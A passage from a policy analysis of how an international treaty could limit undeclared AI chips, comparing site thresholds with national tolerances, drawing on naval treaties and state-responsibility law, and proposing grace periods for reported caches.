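Only the first of these is a matter of counting. For the others, inspectors would need evidence such as training logs, parts of a model, records of data exchanged with other sites, or a witness. An operator can delete files in minutes, so the 24 hours before an inspection are enough time to destroy some of this evidence. Removing the chips is harder, because the draft lets officials watch the site and search vehicles that leave it.

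Under a national tolerance, the inspectors would have to show that these are AI chips, calculate their capacity in H100-equivalents, and confirm that they count towards that country's total. They would also have to check the serial numbers against the declarations, to avoid counting chips the government had already reported. They would not need to know what the chips had been used for. The cache would add 16 H100-equivalents to the known undeclared total even if its owner used it only for weather forecasts.

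The table compares several discoveries under the site rule and under a national tolerance of 10,000 H100-equivalents that includes exempt chips.

| What inspectors find | Site rule alone | National tolerance alone |
|---|---|---|
| One cache of 16, no sign of joint use | Lawful | Adds 16 to the total |
| One cache of 20 | Breach | Adds 20 to the total |
| Two caches of 16 with logs of joint training | Breach, as a cluster of 32 | Adds 32 to the total |
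| 626 separate caches of 16 | Lawful | Total of 10,016, over the tolerance |

A discovered cache is easier to count under the national tolerance, but it is only 0.16% of the 10,000 allowed. To prove an excess by counting alone, inspectors would have to find 626 caches, which would take about 31 years at 20 successful inspections a year. In practice, they would have to infer the total from a few discoveries.

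If inspectors find ten caches in a year and believe that is 1% of the total, they would estimate that the country has 1,000 caches, with 16,000 H100-equivalents. If they actually find 5%, the estimate falls to 200 caches and 3,200 H100-equivalents, well within the tolerance. Ten discoveries could therefore suggest either a breach or compliance, depending on a detection rate that nobody knows, and estimates of chip smuggling have the same problem.

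Tracing serial numbers is a better way to infer the total from one cache. Suppose the 16 chips came from a shipment of 2,000, none of which appears in any declaration. Inspectors could ask the government where the other 1,984 are. The government might show that a dealer sold them to lawful small owners, or that they left the country. If it could not, inspectors would have a specific group of missing chips to pursue. That is stronger evidence than a gap in national statistics, which could be a bookkeeping error.

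Requiring small owners to report their chips would also make each discovery more informative. Under the MIRI draft, a technician who installs 16 H100s in an office has no reason to think anything is wrong. If every lawful cache were on a list, the technician could check it, and an inspector could prove a reporting offence by showing that the chips weren't on it. Some owners would forget to report their chips, so the penalty for a first omission should be small.

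## Whether the national tolerance should grow with a country's economy

The examples so far have given an imaginary country a national tolerance of 10,000 H100-equivalents. A treaty could set the same number for every country, allow each country the same percentage of its own AI chips, or set a number that rises with the size of a country's economy. The choice is difficult because the danger from undeclared chips depends on how many there are, while the error in counting them grows with the country's stock.

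### Danger and counting errors

In discussing old and new chips, Scher and colleagues argue that risk depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips. Their argument also favours the same tolerance for every country, because a training run needs the same amount of compute wherever it happens.

The table shows how long the undeclared chips allowed by a 1% tolerance in each of three countries would take to match the training compute of two existing models. It assumes that each country's undeclared chips are all at one site and run at the 16-bit speed with 50% utilisation. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, according to Scher and colleagues, and Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶.

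| Country's stock (H100-equivalents) | 1% tolerance | Time to match DeepSeek-R1 | Time to match Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 200,000 | 11 hours | 2 months |
| 2 million | 20,000 | 5 days | 19 months |
| 20,000 | 200 | 15 months | 160 years |

The first country could secretly repeat the largest training run on record six times a year while staying within its tolerance. The third country would need more than a lifetime to repeat that run once, but it could still exceed the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in four months.

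These stocks are realistic. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The world had about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so China had roughly 2 million. The United States may have passed 20 million since then.

The main argument for setting the tolerance as a percentage is that counting errors grow with a country's total. With the 3% error assumed earlier, the estimate for the largest country would typically be wrong by 600,000 H100-equivalents. A fixed tolerance of 10,000 would then produce a false alarm 49% of the time if the country had no undeclared chips. For the smallest country, the typical error is 600, so false alarms would almost never happen, but its government could hide half of its chips without exceeding the tolerance.

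To limit false alarms to 5%, the tolerance would have to be about 5% of each country's stock, or 1,000 H100-equivalents for the smallest country and 1 million for the largest. One million H100-equivalents could match Grok 4's training compute in 12 days, so a tolerance that is fair to the largest holder is far too loose to be safe.

A tolerance set as a percentage of the stock is also a poor match for the errors in some countries. Suppose a trading hub keeps 20,000 H100-equivalents but re-exports 500,000 a year. A 1% error in its export records would be 5,000 H100-equivalents, a quarter of its stock. Such a country needs better trade records more than it needs a larger tolerance.

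The argument from counting errors also weakens over time. World AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). At that rate, a 1% tolerance that started at 20,000 would reach about 720,000 after three years. But if a register covered new chips, the counting error would hardly grow, as the earlier example showed. Most of the increase would then only give governments more room to hide chips.

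Neither argument supports scaling the tolerance to the economy. A rich country with few AI chips has little to miscount. It can also pay more easily for the electricity and engineers that a secret project needs, which is a reason to give it a smaller tolerance.

### Three ways to share out the same total

The main argument for scaling the tolerance to the economy is fairness. A large economy has more universities and small companies that lawfully own a few chips, and those chips use up more of the country's tolerance if exempt chips count toward it. The separate limit suggested earlier for chips that small owners have reported would remove much of this problem.

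Giving every country the same tolerance treats governments as legal equals, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does with its 1-tonne ceiling. The AI Diffusion Rule did the same within its middle group of countries, so India and Iceland had the same basic allocation. Setting the tolerance as a percentage of a country's existing chips holds every government to the same standard of bookkeeping, but it allows the most undeclared chips in countries that already have the most chips.

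A treaty that ties the tolerance to the size of a country's economy could borrow the formula in the United Nations scale of assessments. The scale divides the UN's regular budget among members mainly by national income, with reductions for poor and heavily indebted countries. No member pays more than 22% or less than 0.001%, and the General Assembly revises the shares every three years. For 2025 to 2027, the United States pays 22% and China about 20%.

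The next table divides a world tolerance of 200,000 H100-equivalents in each of the three ways. That tolerance is 1% of the stock at the end of 2025. The third country is imaginary, has 20,000 H100-equivalents and pays 1% of the UN budget.

| Country | Equal shares among 190 countries | By share of the world's chips | By UN scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,050 | 144,000 | 44,000 |
| China | 1,050 | 20,000 | 40,000 |
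| Large economy with few chips | 1,050 | 200 | 2,000 |

Under the UN scale, the United States could leave 0.3% of its chips undeclared, China 2%, and the third country 10%. American negotiators would probably object that their country faces the largest counting error but would have one of the tightest tolerances relative to its stock.

Governments would also argue over the formula, each wanting a larger share of the tolerance. With the UN budget they argue for smaller shares, because a larger share costs money. The United States pressed for a lower ceiling on contributions and got it cut from 25% to 22% in 2000. China's economy is about a third smaller than the American one at market exchange rates but about a third larger after adjusting for prices, so the United States would prefer the first measure and China the second.

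### The naval ratios of 1922

The best-known arms treaty with unequal national totals is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. It limited the total tonnage of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) to 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. The American proposal started from the fleets that existed in 1921, so the ratios largely preserved the existing balance of power, as a tolerance based on each country's share of AI chips would.

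Japan's naval planners wanted 70% of the American tonnage, which they thought was the least they needed to defend their own waters. Japan accepted 60%, partly because it could not afford an arms race and partly because the United States and Britain promised not to fortify most of their islands in the western Pacific.

Many Japanese officers continued to resent the ratio. A 1930 treaty gave Japan a better ratio for some smaller ships, but it set off a political crisis in Tokyo. By 1934 Japan was demanding the same upper limit for every navy. The United States and Britain refused because they had to defend more than one ocean. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, and in January 1936 its delegates walked out of the talks on a successor.

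The ratio was not the only cause. Japan had seized Manchuria in 1931 and was planning further expansion, which any naval limit would have hindered. But the ratio gave opponents of the treaty a simple grievance. A chip treaty that let the United States hide seven times as many chips as China would create a similar grievance. That ratio would be harder to justify than the naval one, because the United States could not argue that it needs more undeclared chips for its defence.

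The Washington treaty also had a gap much like the one a site threshold leaves. Cruisers of up to 10,000 tons, with guns of up to 8 inches, did not count towards any national total. All five navies began building cruisers at or near that limit, and the 1930 treaty had to cap the total cruiser tonnage of the three largest.

### Half of American sales

A more recent ratio applies to AI chips. In January 2026 the United States began considering licences to sell China chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200, which has the same arithmetic speed as an H100 but more memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires the seller to show, for each chip model, that the total computing power exported to China and Macau is at most half of what it has shipped to American customers. The comparison covers the period from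 the model's first commercial shipment in the United States to the date of the application. One stated aim is to keep China's advanced computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States.

CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) calculated what this means in chips. Nvidia had sold about 2 million H200s, and CNAS assumed that 85% went to American customers, so China could buy half as many as those customers had, or 850,000. Adding a similar AMD chip brings the total to about 890,000 H200-equivalents, twice the capacity of the world's largest data centre at the time. If the government licensed every model that the rule allows, the total would be 2.3 million.

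Even with a ratio of one half, 890,000 of these chips could match Grok 4 in about 13 days. The ratio was meant to preserve an American lead, while a treaty would aim to prevent dangerous training runs. CNAS notes that the lead would widen if American computing power kept tripling each year while exports to China stayed fixed, but the chips already in China would be just as capable of training a dangerous model.

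The rule also shows that the growth of a percentage cap depends on what it is a percentage of. American customers moved on to newer chips in early 2025, so cumulative sales of the H200, on which the cap is based, have almost stopped growing, and the cap is nearly fixed. If the cap were instead half of all American AI computing power, it would roughly triple every year.

CNAS considers the cap current policy, not a hard constraint, because the government can change the rule or approve exports above it. By November 2026, companies had asked to sell China 3.4 million AI chips and the government had approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The approved number is close to CNAS's estimate of the cap, although the committee counted chips without converting them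 to H200-equivalents.

However, a country may receive fewer chips than its export licences allow. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the third quarter of 2026 and then stopped shipping them, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). At $25,000 each, that would be about 96,000 chips. A treaty that based its tolerance on licences could therefore overstate a country's stock several times over, and the licences would not include smuggled chips.

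### The sum of 190 tolerances

An equal tolerance that seems modest for one country can be large for the world. If 190 countries could each have 10,000 undeclared H100-equivalents, the total would be

190 × 10,000 = 1,900,000

That is almost a tenth of the world's stock at the end of 2025, and enough for 59 training runs like Grok 4's in a year. Most countries have far fewer than 10,000 AI chips, so the real total would start much lower. But smugglers and secret projects could tell from the unused allowances where they could put chips without raising an alarm.

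To keep the world's undeclared chips below the 32,000 H100-equivalents that could match Grok 4 in a year, an equal limit for each of the 190 countries could be only 168. Limits set as a percentage of the chip stock, or as shares based on the UN scale, avoid this problem because their sum does not depend on the number of countries. With percentage limits, though, the world total still grows with the stock.

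Equal tolerances also favour groups of small countries over single large ones. The 27 members of the European Union would be allowed a total of 270,000 undeclared H100-equivalents, compared with 10,000 for the United States. If each member kept its chips in one hall and the 27 halls were linked to train one model, the dispersal penalty would reduce their useful capacity to between 124,000 and 142,000 H100-equivalents, based on the earlier estimates. That would still be enough to match the training compute of Grok 4 about four times a year.

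To enforce a ban on such pooling, inspectors would need to know who was using the chips as well as where they were. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), an American export rule issued in November 2026 requires data centres abroad to identify their end users if they serve companies from countries such as China and Russia. The rule also adds licensing requirements for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of diversion. A treaty could similarly apply closer checks to countries that handle many chips for others, whatever the size of their economies.

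### A fixed tolerance with closer monitoring of large holders

The parties could keep the tolerance fixed and monitor countries with large chip holdings more closely, until the counting error is small enough for that tolerance. Nuclear safeguards work similarly, since a significant quantity is the same in every country and inspectors generally do more work where there is more material.

A tolerance of 10,000 H100-equivalents requires an estimate of a country's stock that is accurate to within about 6,000. For a country with 2 million, that is the 0.3% error worked out earlier. For a country with 20,000, it is 30%, which ordinary trade records could probably achieve unless the country is a trading hub. For a country with 20 million, it is 0.03%. No estimate from sales and customs figures will be that accurate, so the largest holders would need a full register of serial numbers, inspectors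 at chip factories and proof that scrapped chips were destroyed.

Most of this burden would fall on the United States and China, which have about 82% of the computing power, according to Epoch AI. They also have the most reason to accept it, because each wants assurance about the other. The draft by Scher and colleagues already supports separate verification efforts by the two governments.

A tolerance of 10,000 would still be too generous for countries with few chips and for the world as a whole. The treaty could allow each country 10,000 H100-equivalents or 5% of its stock, whichever is lower. The United States and China would have 10,000 each. All other countries together had about 3.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so their tolerances would total at most 180,000. The world total would be at most 200,000, compared with 1.9 million if every country were allowed 10,000. A minimum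 of 16 per country, to avoid disputes over one or two servers, would add no more than about 3,000.

The percentage would still let small holders' tolerances grow, but only up to 10,000 chips each. The parties would need to lower that limit as training methods improve.

Chips that companies sold before any register existed are the hardest to account for. Even with close monitoring, inspectors could not reduce the error for 20 million such chips to 0.03% in the first few years. The treaty could give old chips a temporary allowance, set as a percentage of the stock on the day the treaty takes effect, and reduce it on a fixed schedule. At 5%, a country with 20 million H100-equivalents would start with an allowance of 1 million. The other parties would have to accept the risk that up to 1 million chips were undeclared until searches and scrap records made the count more accurate, or delay the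 treaty while they improved the count.

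## When a state answers for chips held by companies and criminals

A national tolerance makes a government answer for chips it may not own or know about. Suppose a smuggling ring hides 5,000 H100-equivalents in a country with a tolerance of 10,000. The ring has used up half the tolerance, although nobody in the government ordered or paid for the chips. General international law would usually not hold the government responsible for what the ring does, so negotiators have to decide whether a chip treaty should.

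### Conduct that counts as the state's own

In 2001 the International Law Commission, a group of legal experts elected by the UN General Assembly, completed a set of articles on when a state is responsible for a wrong. The articles are not a treaty, but courts rely on them heavily. The United Nations' *Materials on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2012) records 154 instances of courts and tribunals referring to them up to January 2010. Under the articles, a state is responsible for conduct that is legally its own and breaks one of its international obligations.

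Article 4 covers the organs of the state, from ministries and courts to armies and town councils. If a provincial police force seized 40 H100s and secretly kept them running, the country would answer for it, even if the police had disobeyed orders. A government cannot avoid this responsibility by giving each ministry a separate legal identity.

Article 8 covers private people who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. The state must have directed or controlled the particular operation, which is hard to prove. In 1986 the International Court of Justice (ICJ) found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels in Nicaragua, but did not hold it responsible for all of their abuses, because heavy support did not prove "effective control" of the operations. In 1999 the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia preferred a looser test of "overall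 control" for organised armed groups, but the ICJ kept to the stricter test in 2007.

Article 11 covers private conduct that a state later adopts. When militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, the seizure was at first their own act, but the occupation became Iran's act once Ayatollah Khomeini approved it and the authorities decided to continue it. Merely acknowledging that something happened is not adoption, so a government that announces it has found a smuggler's cache of chips does not become responsible for the smuggling. If it takes over the cache and continues the smuggler's training run, it is responsible for the run.

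Outside such cases, companies and criminals act for themselves. The law does not make states answer for everything their citizens and companies do, though in theory it could. The International Law Commission explains that this is partly out of respect for the autonomy of people who act on their own account.

### The duty to take care

A state can still be responsible for its own failure to deal with private conduct. If a mob storms an embassy, for example, the host state is responsible for any failure to protect the building, though not for the attack itself. The usual standard is due diligence, which requires a reasonable effort but not success.

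The Corfu Channel case shows how a court decides what a government knew. In 1946 two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. The ICJ never established who had laid the mines. It held in 1949 that control of a territory does not by itself prove that a government knew what happened there. But a state can rarely collect evidence on another's territory, so the court let Britain rely more freely on circumstantial evidence. Albania had watched the channel closely and could hardly have missed the minelaying, so the court concluded that Albania must have known about the mines and should have warned ships.

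A hall with 5,000 H100-equivalents would draw about 5 megawatts. If a state-owned power company had connected it to the grid, inspectors could likewise argue that the government must have known something was there. They could not easily argue this about 16 chips in a rented office.

In the Pulp Mills case of 2010, Argentina complained about mills that Uruguay had authorised on the river between them. The ICJ held that due diligence requires a state to adopt suitable rules and enforce them vigilantly, including by monitoring private operators. A government that banned undeclared clusters but never checked chip dealers' records would fail this test.

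In 2011 the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea gave an advisory opinion on states that sponsor companies to mine the deep seabed. These states must "ensure" that the companies obey the rules, which the Chamber interpreted as a duty to make the best possible efforts, with stricter demands for riskier activities. It did not want a lower standard for poorer states, because companies might then set up wherever the checks were weakest. It also accepted that damage might go uncompensated if the company could not pay and its sponsor had done everything required. Under a similar rule for chips, no government would answer for a hidden cluster if the state responsible for preventing it had done everything required.

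### Treaties that go further

Negotiators can close that gap. According to the commentary in the United Nations volume, each treaty's terms determine whether a state must be at fault, and a state may give a specific guarantee about conduct that would not otherwise count as its own.

Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, reproduced in an OPCW paper on putting the Convention into national law, requires each state to forbid people and companies on its territory from doing anything the Convention forbids to states. The state must back the ban with criminal penalties, apply them to its citizens abroad, and not permit prohibited activity anywhere under its control. VERTIC's guidance for governments, *National Implementation Measures*, explains that Article VI also requires states to regulate private work with toxic chemicals. A Hong Kong bill to apply the Convention would require anyone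 who finds a suspected chemical weapon to notify customs or another authorised officer, according to the Legislative Council there.

If a gang makes sarin despite good laws and competent police, the state has not necessarily broken Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention. But the Convention also requires a state to destroy any chemical weapons in places under its jurisdiction or control, whoever made them and whether or not the government was to blame.

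Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in April 2004, extends similar duties to countries that have not joined the weapons treaties. It requires all UN members to enforce laws against private groups that try to make or acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Members must also account for related materials, guard them and control their export. The resolution lets each government decide which measures are "appropriate" and "effective". It created a committee to review national reports but no inspectorate. A similar resolution on AI chips could bind governments that refused to sign a treaty, but any of the council's five permanent members could veto it.

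### A private programme that the state did not know about

The case of the Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyo shows how these rules apply to a hidden private programme. Its chemists first made sarin in 1993, and it built a production plant at its compound near Mount Fuji, buying the ingredients through front companies. Japan had signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993 but did not ratify it until September 1995, and the treaty took effect only in 1997. When Aum began making sarin, no Japanese law specifically made it a crime to produce it.

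Aum was not an organ of the Japanese state, and no government body directed it or adopted its acts, so its attacks were not Japan's under the Commission's articles. Whether Japan took enough care depends on which date we consider. In June 1994, the group released sarin in the city of Matsumoto, killing several people. The following month, people living near the compound complained of fumes. By November, police had found traces of sarin by-products in soil from the area, and a national newspaper reported this on 1 January 1995. The police did not raid the compound until 22 March, two days after members attacked the Tokyo subway.

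Japan would have had a good defence for 1993 under a fault-based rule, but a weak one after November 1994. A strict rule would have made Japan answerable from the first batch.

The Convention might not have exposed the plant even if it had been in force. One of the group's starting materials, phosphorus trichloride, is a Schedule 3 chemical, so states do not declare how much of it they consume. A domestic buyer could have obtained tonnes of it without appearing in a declaration to the OPCW. Article VII would have required a law against making sarin, and that law would have given the police clearer grounds to act sooner.

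Japan had strong reasons of its own to stop a group that was killing its citizens. A government may care much less about a smuggler's chips, which harm nobody nearby and might one day be useful to it. A chip treaty therefore has to provide more of the incentive to search for them.

### What the MIRI draft requires

The draft by Scher and colleagues holds governments to several standards. Each government "ensures" that covered clusters are in declared facilities, but need only make "reasonable efforts" to detect new ones. If "ensures" has the meaning that the Seabed Chamber gave it, a government that searched diligently but missed a cluster would not be in breach. The duty to locate every cluster within 120 days reads more like a guarantee.

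An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same mixture. It also requires governments to "prohibit and prevent" the development of superintelligence within their borders. A duty to prevent can still be a duty of effort. In 2007 the ICJ found that Serbia had not itself committed the genocide at Srebrenica but had broken its duty to prevent it. That duty did not require Serbia to succeed, but it did require Serbia to use its influence over those responsible, which it had not done.

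Drafters who added a national tolerance to either version would need to choose its standard.

### 5,000 smuggled chips under two rules

Under a strict rule, every undeclared AI chip on a country's territory counts towards its total. Under a fault rule, a chip counts only if the government knew about it or should have found it.

Suppose the country with the smuggling ring also has 7,000 undeclared H100-equivalents in lawful small clusters, which count towards its tolerance of 10,000. If the ring's 5,000 count too, the country is 2,000 over. Those 5,000 would cost about $125–156 million at 2025 prices, and they are less than 1% of what Epoch AI estimates smugglers have taken into China. At one site, they could reach the MIRI draft's training ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in under five days, assuming the 16-bit speed and 50% utilisation.

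| What the government did | Total under the strict rule | Total under the fault rule |
|---|---|---|
| Searched properly but found nothing | 12,000, over the tolerance | 7,000, within it |
| Ignored clear warnings | 12,000, over | 12,000, over |
| Found the chips and kept quiet | 12,000, over | 12,000, over |
| Found the chips and declared them | 7,000, within | 7,000, within |

Under the strict rule, a government benefits from finding the chips, because declaring them reduces its total from 12,000 to 7,000. Under the fault rule, a government that has met the minimum standard of care already has a total of 7,000 and gains nothing by looking harder. If it does find the chips, it must either declare them or become guilty of hiding them, so it may prefer not to find them.

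The fault rule also favours owners who scatter their chips. A government should probably notice 5,000 chips in one hall, but could plausibly miss them in 313 caches of 16. The scattered chips would then not count toward the national total, even though the total was meant to cover chips split into small caches.

A third difficulty is proving what the government knew. A national balance estimates how many chips are missing, but it can't show whether a minister knew about them. Inspectors who find a cache need only count it under the strict rule, but under the fault rule they also need police files, warnings or witnesses, most of which the government controls. They could infer that the government knew, as the ICJ did with Albania, but small caches provide little evidence for that inference.

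In a post about cheating, a MIRI researcher guesses that 10,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring under the proposed agreement. If private owners hid most of these well, a fault rule would count few of them towards any country's total.

The main objection to the strict rule is that it can punish a government for being the victim of a crime. A trading hub with a small police force could exceed its tolerance because of one shipment. A hostile state could smuggle in chips and then tip off the inspectors. These are good reasons not to impose sanctions automatically, but the chips are just as dangerous whether or not the government is to blame.

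A treaty could therefore count chips strictly but make penalties depend on fault. If a country exceeded the tolerance, its government would have to explain the gap, search for the chips and admit inspectors. Under the MIRI draft, the Executive Council can respond to a violation by demanding more monitoring, requiring a country to give up AI hardware, or calling for sanctions. The first two could apply even to a blameless government, but sanctions would require evidence that it had known about the chips or failed to search properly. The treaty could list what a proper search involves, such as auditing dealers, checking unexplained power use and following up every credible tip within a month.

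This arrangement would still be weak against the United States and China, since either could veto a finding against itself, just as it could block an inspection.

The draft also lets a government take "protective actions", including cyberattacks and military strikes on AI hardware, against a state "or other actor" that is trying to build superintelligence. Any unauthorised development that breaks the training limits is presumed to have that aim. If the smuggling ring began a prohibited run, another country could claim a right to destroy the ring's chips, even though the host government had done nothing wrong. Such force is meant to be a last resort, but the possibility gives governments a strong reason to find private caches before anyone else does.

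### A grace period for chips that a government reports

The strict rule encourages searching only if a government can safely report what it finds. If a report amounts to confessing a breach, silence may be cheaper. Let *r* be the penalty after a voluntary report, *c* the penalty if others discover a find that the government concealed, and *q* the chance that they discover it. Reporting costs the government less when

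r < q × c

Suppose the ordinary penalty for undeclared chips is 1 and the chance of discovery is 20%. If the penalty is the same whether the government reports the chips or is caught concealing them, reporting brings a penalty of 1 and silence brings an average penalty of 0.2. Tripling the penalty for concealment raises that average to 0.6, which is still below 1. Waiving the penalty for voluntary reports makes reporting the better choice even when the chance of discovery is low, unless the government wants to keep the chips for itself.

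Governments have responded leniently to such reports under other weapons treaties. In 2003 Albania told the OPCW that it had found about 16 tonnes of chemical agent, mostly mustard gas, left over from its communist period. That was 16 times the Convention's limit for a whole country. Other members did not punish Albania, and the United States helped pay for the destruction, which finished in 2007. In 2004 South Korea told the IAEA that scientists at a government institute had enriched a fraction of a gram of uranium in 2000 without the government's knowledge. The IAEA's board expressed serious concern but did not refer the country to the Security Council. Both governments were on good terms with the United States, so a rival might not expect the same treatment unless the chip treaty promised it.

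The MIRI draft requires a government that discovers a prohibited training run to report and halt it, but contains no such promise. It also sets no separate deadline for reporting newly found chips. Register updates can be 90 days apart, and in that time the ring's 5,000 H100-equivalents could complete about 19 runs at the training ceiling. A grace period should therefore allow time for the paperwork but not let the chips keep running. The government could be required to switch them off at once, notify the treaty body within, say, three days, and let inspectors seal them. It could then have 90 days to trace the sellers and move the hardware to a declared facility.

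A dishonest government could abuse the waiver by running a secret project and then pretending to discover a criminal ring just before inspectors arrived. The waiver should therefore exclude chips that the state bought or paid for, and any chips at a site that another party has already asked about. Inspectors should also be able to question the suspects and see the invoices, since a real police raid usually produces both.

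### State caches that look private

A government might instead pay 313 companies to buy 16 H100-equivalents each. Under the *Nicaragua* test, funding alone would not make the companies' conduct the state's own. Owning the companies would not be enough either, because the commentary in the United Nations volume treats a state-owned company as separate from the state unless it exercises public powers or the state uses its control to achieve a particular result.

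If a state told the chips' holders to connect their caches and train a model, the training run would be the state's act. But inspectors would have to find those instructions, which officials can give in person. Governments have also long described their agents as private citizens. After a group of Israelis captured the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann in Argentina in 1960, Israel's foreign minister called them volunteers and neither admitted nor denied her government's involvement.

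Under strict counting, the disguise does not reduce the country's total, because the 5,000 H100-equivalents count no matter who owns them. The disguise still matters for penalties. A treaty could presume that a cache belongs to the state if public money paid for most of it, if officials can decide what it runs, or if the government receives the resulting model. The government could rebut the presumption by opening the company's accounts. Ordinary research grants would need an exception, or every public university's chips would count as a state cache. This test would work alongside rules that add up the holdings of companies under one owner.

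### Chips abroad and chips rented remotely

Suppose a company from country A keeps 5,000 undeclared H100-equivalents in country B and rents them to a customer in country C. If all three countries had to count them, they would appear as 15,000 in the world total. The simplest rule is to count them once, in country B, because its police can enter the building.

The other two governments would still need duties. Country A could require its companies to report the chips they own abroad, and could share those reports with country B. Country C could make it a crime for its residents to train a prohibited model on a computer anywhere in the world. Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention is a precedent, since it requires member states to extend their criminal law to citizens abroad. If a foreign government controls the chips, they should also count towards its total, as suggested earlier.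 The chips would then be counted twice, to penalize that government for hiding them abroad.

If the data centre in country B has declared its chips, renting them out does not add to any country's undeclared total. The remaining risk is that the customer misuses them. MIRI relies on monitoring inside declared data centres to stop people in countries outside the agreement from training prohibited models remotely.

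### Countries outside the agreement

A treaty's limits on undeclared chips do not bind a country that has not joined. Members could try to keep chips from reaching such countries. The earlier draft treaty sets a presumption against selling them AI chips or the equipment to make them. MIRI also proposes offering them access to supervised computing power if they join, and threatening trade restrictions if they do not.

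MIRI warns that members might secretly move projects to countries outside the treaty. A tolerance that counted only the chips on a member's territory would make this attractive, since 5,000 chips shipped to such a country would no longer count towards any member's total. Until the receiving country joins, the chips could keep counting towards the member they came from, or towards the member whose companies control them. This would give exporters' governments a reason to check where shipments end up. It would not work for chips that left before the treaty began, or for chips that an outside country makes itself.

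A similar problem arises where a member government has lost control of part of its territory. In the comments on MIRI's post about cheating, a reader asked what would stop a Latin American drug cartel from building superintelligence with surplus chips. The MIRI researcher compared this to keeping weapons of mass destruction from terrorists, suggested cracking down on smuggling, and expected that few people with the necessary skills would join a cartel.

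Due diligence does not require a state to do the impossible, so if police cannot safely enter a region, a fault rule might leave the cartel's chips there out of every country's total. Under the strict rule they would still count, and the other parties would know that the country needed help. Sanctions would probably make such a government less able to recover the chips, so it would be better to send inspectors, share intelligence and fund the police.
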